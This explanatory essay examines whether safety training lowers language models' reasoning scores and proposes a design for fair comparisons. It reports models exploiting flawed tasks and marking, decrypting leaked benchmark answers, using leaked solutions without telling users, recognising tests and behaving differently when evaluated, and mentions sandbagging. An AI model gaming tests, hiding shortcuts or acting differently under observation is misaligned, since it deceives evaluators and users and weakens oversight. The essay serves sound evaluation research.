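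The June score is what one would expect from a model that calls almost everything composite, as GPT-4 did for nearly 99% of the numbers. The March score looks like real skill, but a very simple rule could produce it. Chen and colleagues drew their composite numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Anyone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score

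½ × 100% + ½ × 67% ≈ 84%

Narayanan and Kapoor tested composites that were each the product of two primes, which excludes most of the easy ones, and the March version almost always called them prime. The two results are therefore compatible. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March responses and found the reasoning mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven, but eight responses are too few to show how the model handled the other 992 numbers.

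The revised paper contains better evidence about what changed. Chen and colleagues had told the model to think step by step. In March it wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, and in June it wrote four, which is enough for "[No]" and nothing else. They also tested both versions without that instruction, and on a second problem, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

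| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, step-by-step instruction | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes, direct answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, step-by-step instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, direct answer | 27.0% | 32.0% |

When both versions answered directly, the June version did somewhat worse on primes and somewhat better on happy numbers. The large losses appeared only when the tester asked for written steps, which the June version didn't provide. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the model's behaviour had changed more than its ability, but it doesn't prove that the June version could still carry out the steps. A prompt that got it to write them would have shown whether it could.

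GPT-3.5 seemed to improve over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2% on questions about prime numbers, but part of that gain also came from a change in how it wrote its answers. The March version tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct answer, "Yes", but it was scored on the "No".

Even if GPT-4 had lost ability, nobody outside OpenAI could have established that safety training was the cause. Chen and colleagues call the company's updates opaque because users could not tell when or how a model had changed. Unannounced updates are still a problem in 2026, now that a developer can alter a product by adjusting a filter without changing the weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A tester can limit the problem by recording the exact versions and running both at the same time.

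The tester's tasks and software can also change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models. Without retesting, an apparent gain from one model to the next might have come from the software.

### Thinking time and tools

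A model's score depends on how much it is allowed to write and on the harness that runs it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests of hacking skill by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

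OpenAI recommends different set-ups for different claims. To measure the best a model can do, a tester should use the strongest tools and the largest budget that a capable user would have. To compare two models, the tester should give both the same tasks, marking and budget, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses fixed beforehand.

Testing two versions under identical conditions can still favour one of them. Some safety training teaches a model to reason through a policy before it answers. If the restricted version spends 500 tokens on this and the limit is 5,000, it has a tenth fewer tokens for the problem itself and may run out on the longest problems. This would make the model less useful to someone with the same limit, but it would not be a loss of reasoning ability. Testing at several limits would distinguish a shortage of tokens from weaker reasoning, because the shortage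 should stop affecting scores once the limit is high enough.

Cheating is a less obvious problem. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their marking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about six hours. If safety training makes a model less willing to cheat, its score on a flawed test will fall even though it reasons as well as before. Reviewers therefore need to read a sample of the successes from both versions.

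### Tests that are too easy or have leaked

An easy test makes differences look smaller. Suppose both versions solve the 90 easy questions on a 100-question test, and the less restricted one also solves the ten hard ones. If the restriction makes the other version fail two of the hard questions, its score is only two points lower. On a test with only hard questions, the same failure rate would lower its score by 20 points.

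Two versions of a model can both score near the maximum on a test and still differ a great deal in ability. A helpful-only version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored high enough on a simulated political influence campaign to suggest that it had crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. Errors in the answer key also make high scores harder to interpret. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 96%, and the missing points reflect those errors.

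Models can also find a test's answers instead of working them out. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes BrowseComp, a test of searching for obscure information online. Answers to such tests leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and software forums, where a model can come across them while searching. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

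If a share *ℓ* of the questions has leaked and both versions use the leaked answers, a true difference of *d* shrinks to

observed difference = (1 − *ℓ*)*d*

If a quarter of the questions had leaked, a four-point loss would look like a three-point loss. The error could be larger, and in either direction, if one version is more likely than the other to use the leaked material it finds.

Models vary in how they handle leaked answers. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, more often than Mythos 5 did. The sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the newer model is worse. The usual precaution against leaks is to write new questions, keep them private and cut off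 web access.

### Models that recognise a test

Many recent models can detect when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that the problem becomes harder to detect as models grow more capable.

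Recognising a test does not always change a model's result. OpenAI describes an experiment by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in a control condition. The model still answered nearly all the questions correctly.

A model's belief about the purpose of a test may matter more than its knowledge that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. True and false descriptions changed the rate in opposite directions.

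An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 fits this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut. The share of attempts that took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7% when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

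These experiments concern safety tests, not reasoning tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that a safety test measures what a model tends to do, while a capability test, such as a reasoning test, measures what it can do. A model that recognises a mathematics exam has no obvious reason to do anything except solve the problems. Theory-of-mind results are more likely to be affected, because a model might mistake a story about deception or hurt feelings for a test of its own conduct.

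For a comparison between two versions, recognition matters only if it affects them differently. If it changes a model's score by *e* points whenever it occurs, and the versions recognise the test at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, it adds a false difference of

*e*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes rates from Anthropic's own audits. Internal signs of recognising a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 35% of Mythos 5.1's. At those rates, an effect of ten points would produce a false difference of 0.8 points. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how recognition changes the model's behaviour, so the real value of *e* is unknown even for the audits.

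A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, a behaviour called sandbagging, if a high score would conflict with some goal it has.

### Who can test an unrestricted version?

With an open model, researchers can make their own less restricted version. With a commercial model, they depend on the developer.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with fewer filters. A psychologist studying theory of mind would fit neither programme but would lose little, because stories about umbrellas and birthday cakes should rarely trigger filters for hacking or biology. A helpful-only model would be much more useful to the psychologist, but these programmes don't provide one.

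Professional evaluators get more access. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have been able to read the reasoning of OpenAI's models in their evaluations. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

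This makes an independent comparison of reasoning scores more feasible than it was a year ago. But the evaluators mainly want to know whether models are dangerous. A small loss on mathematics or false-belief questions matters less to them, so someone would have to persuade them to spend time on it.

Developers could make the question easier to answer by publishing more. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an essay from FAR.AI, calls for safety results from before and after safeguards are added, and says government institutes should have secure access to models without safeguards. When FAR.AI reviewed the models of the time, OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards.

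FAR.AI's own experiment shows why both figures are useful. As in the Llama experiments, the researchers measured knowledge and compliance separately, this time with harmless chemistry questions and dangerous rewrites of them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

The proposal covers only dangerous abilities, but scores for mathematics and theory of mind would be safer to publish than scores on weapons questions.

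### A design for a fair comparison

A developer could run a fair test of safety training on a commercial model, and a university team could run the same test on an open one.

1. **Make matched versions.** Start with a model that follows requests but has had no training to refuse. Give one copy a mixture of reasoning problems and safety examples. Give another copy the same reasoning problems, with harmless requests and helpful answers in place of the safety examples. Match the two sets in number and length, and have the model write all the responses itself, so that neither copy learns from unfamiliar text. Repeat this with different random settings to make five pairs.

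2. **Write new questions and keep them private.** Try out 200 of them first, discard any that every version gets right, and measure how often the versions disagree. With 10% disagreement, an equivalence test with a two-point margin needs about 2,100 questions. With 20%, it needs about 4,300. Mathematics and theory of mind each need their own full set, because a result for one says little about the other.

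3. **Test both versions under the same conditions.** Use the same instructions, tools and token limit, run the versions over the same days and turn off web access. Then repeat part of the test with ten times the limit. For half of the questions, picked at random, add a sentence stating truthfully that this is a test of reasoning. If the gap between the versions changes with the extra room or the added sentence, it is at least partly a product of the test conditions.

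4. **Count abstentions separately.** Someone who doesn't know which version wrote each answer should mark it right, wrong or abstained, and the report should give all three counts. Afterwards, put every question to both versions again with an instruction to choose the most likely answer. Rewording the question in this way recovered GPT-4's lost score on faux pas. If the gap closes, the restricted version was withholding answers.

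5. **Check whether a remaining gap is permanent.** Give both versions a short course of training on a few hundred harmless reasoning problems. If the restricted version quickly catches up, it probably still had the ability but was not using it. If it stays behind, a real loss becomes the more likely explanation.

6. **Fix the conclusions in advance.** Before the test, publish the two-point margin and the rule for interpreting the interval. Calculate the interval from the differences within the five pairs, so that it reflects luck in training as well as in the questions. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 90% interval extends about 1.4 points on either side of the average. An average loss of half a point would then count as equivalent, and an average loss of one point would leave the matter open.

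Other restrictions take fewer steps to test. A researcher can test a filter by switching it on and off and recording every question on which it intervenes. To test a system prompt, the researcher can replace it with a neutral one of the same length. A test of refusal ablation also needs the random-signal control.
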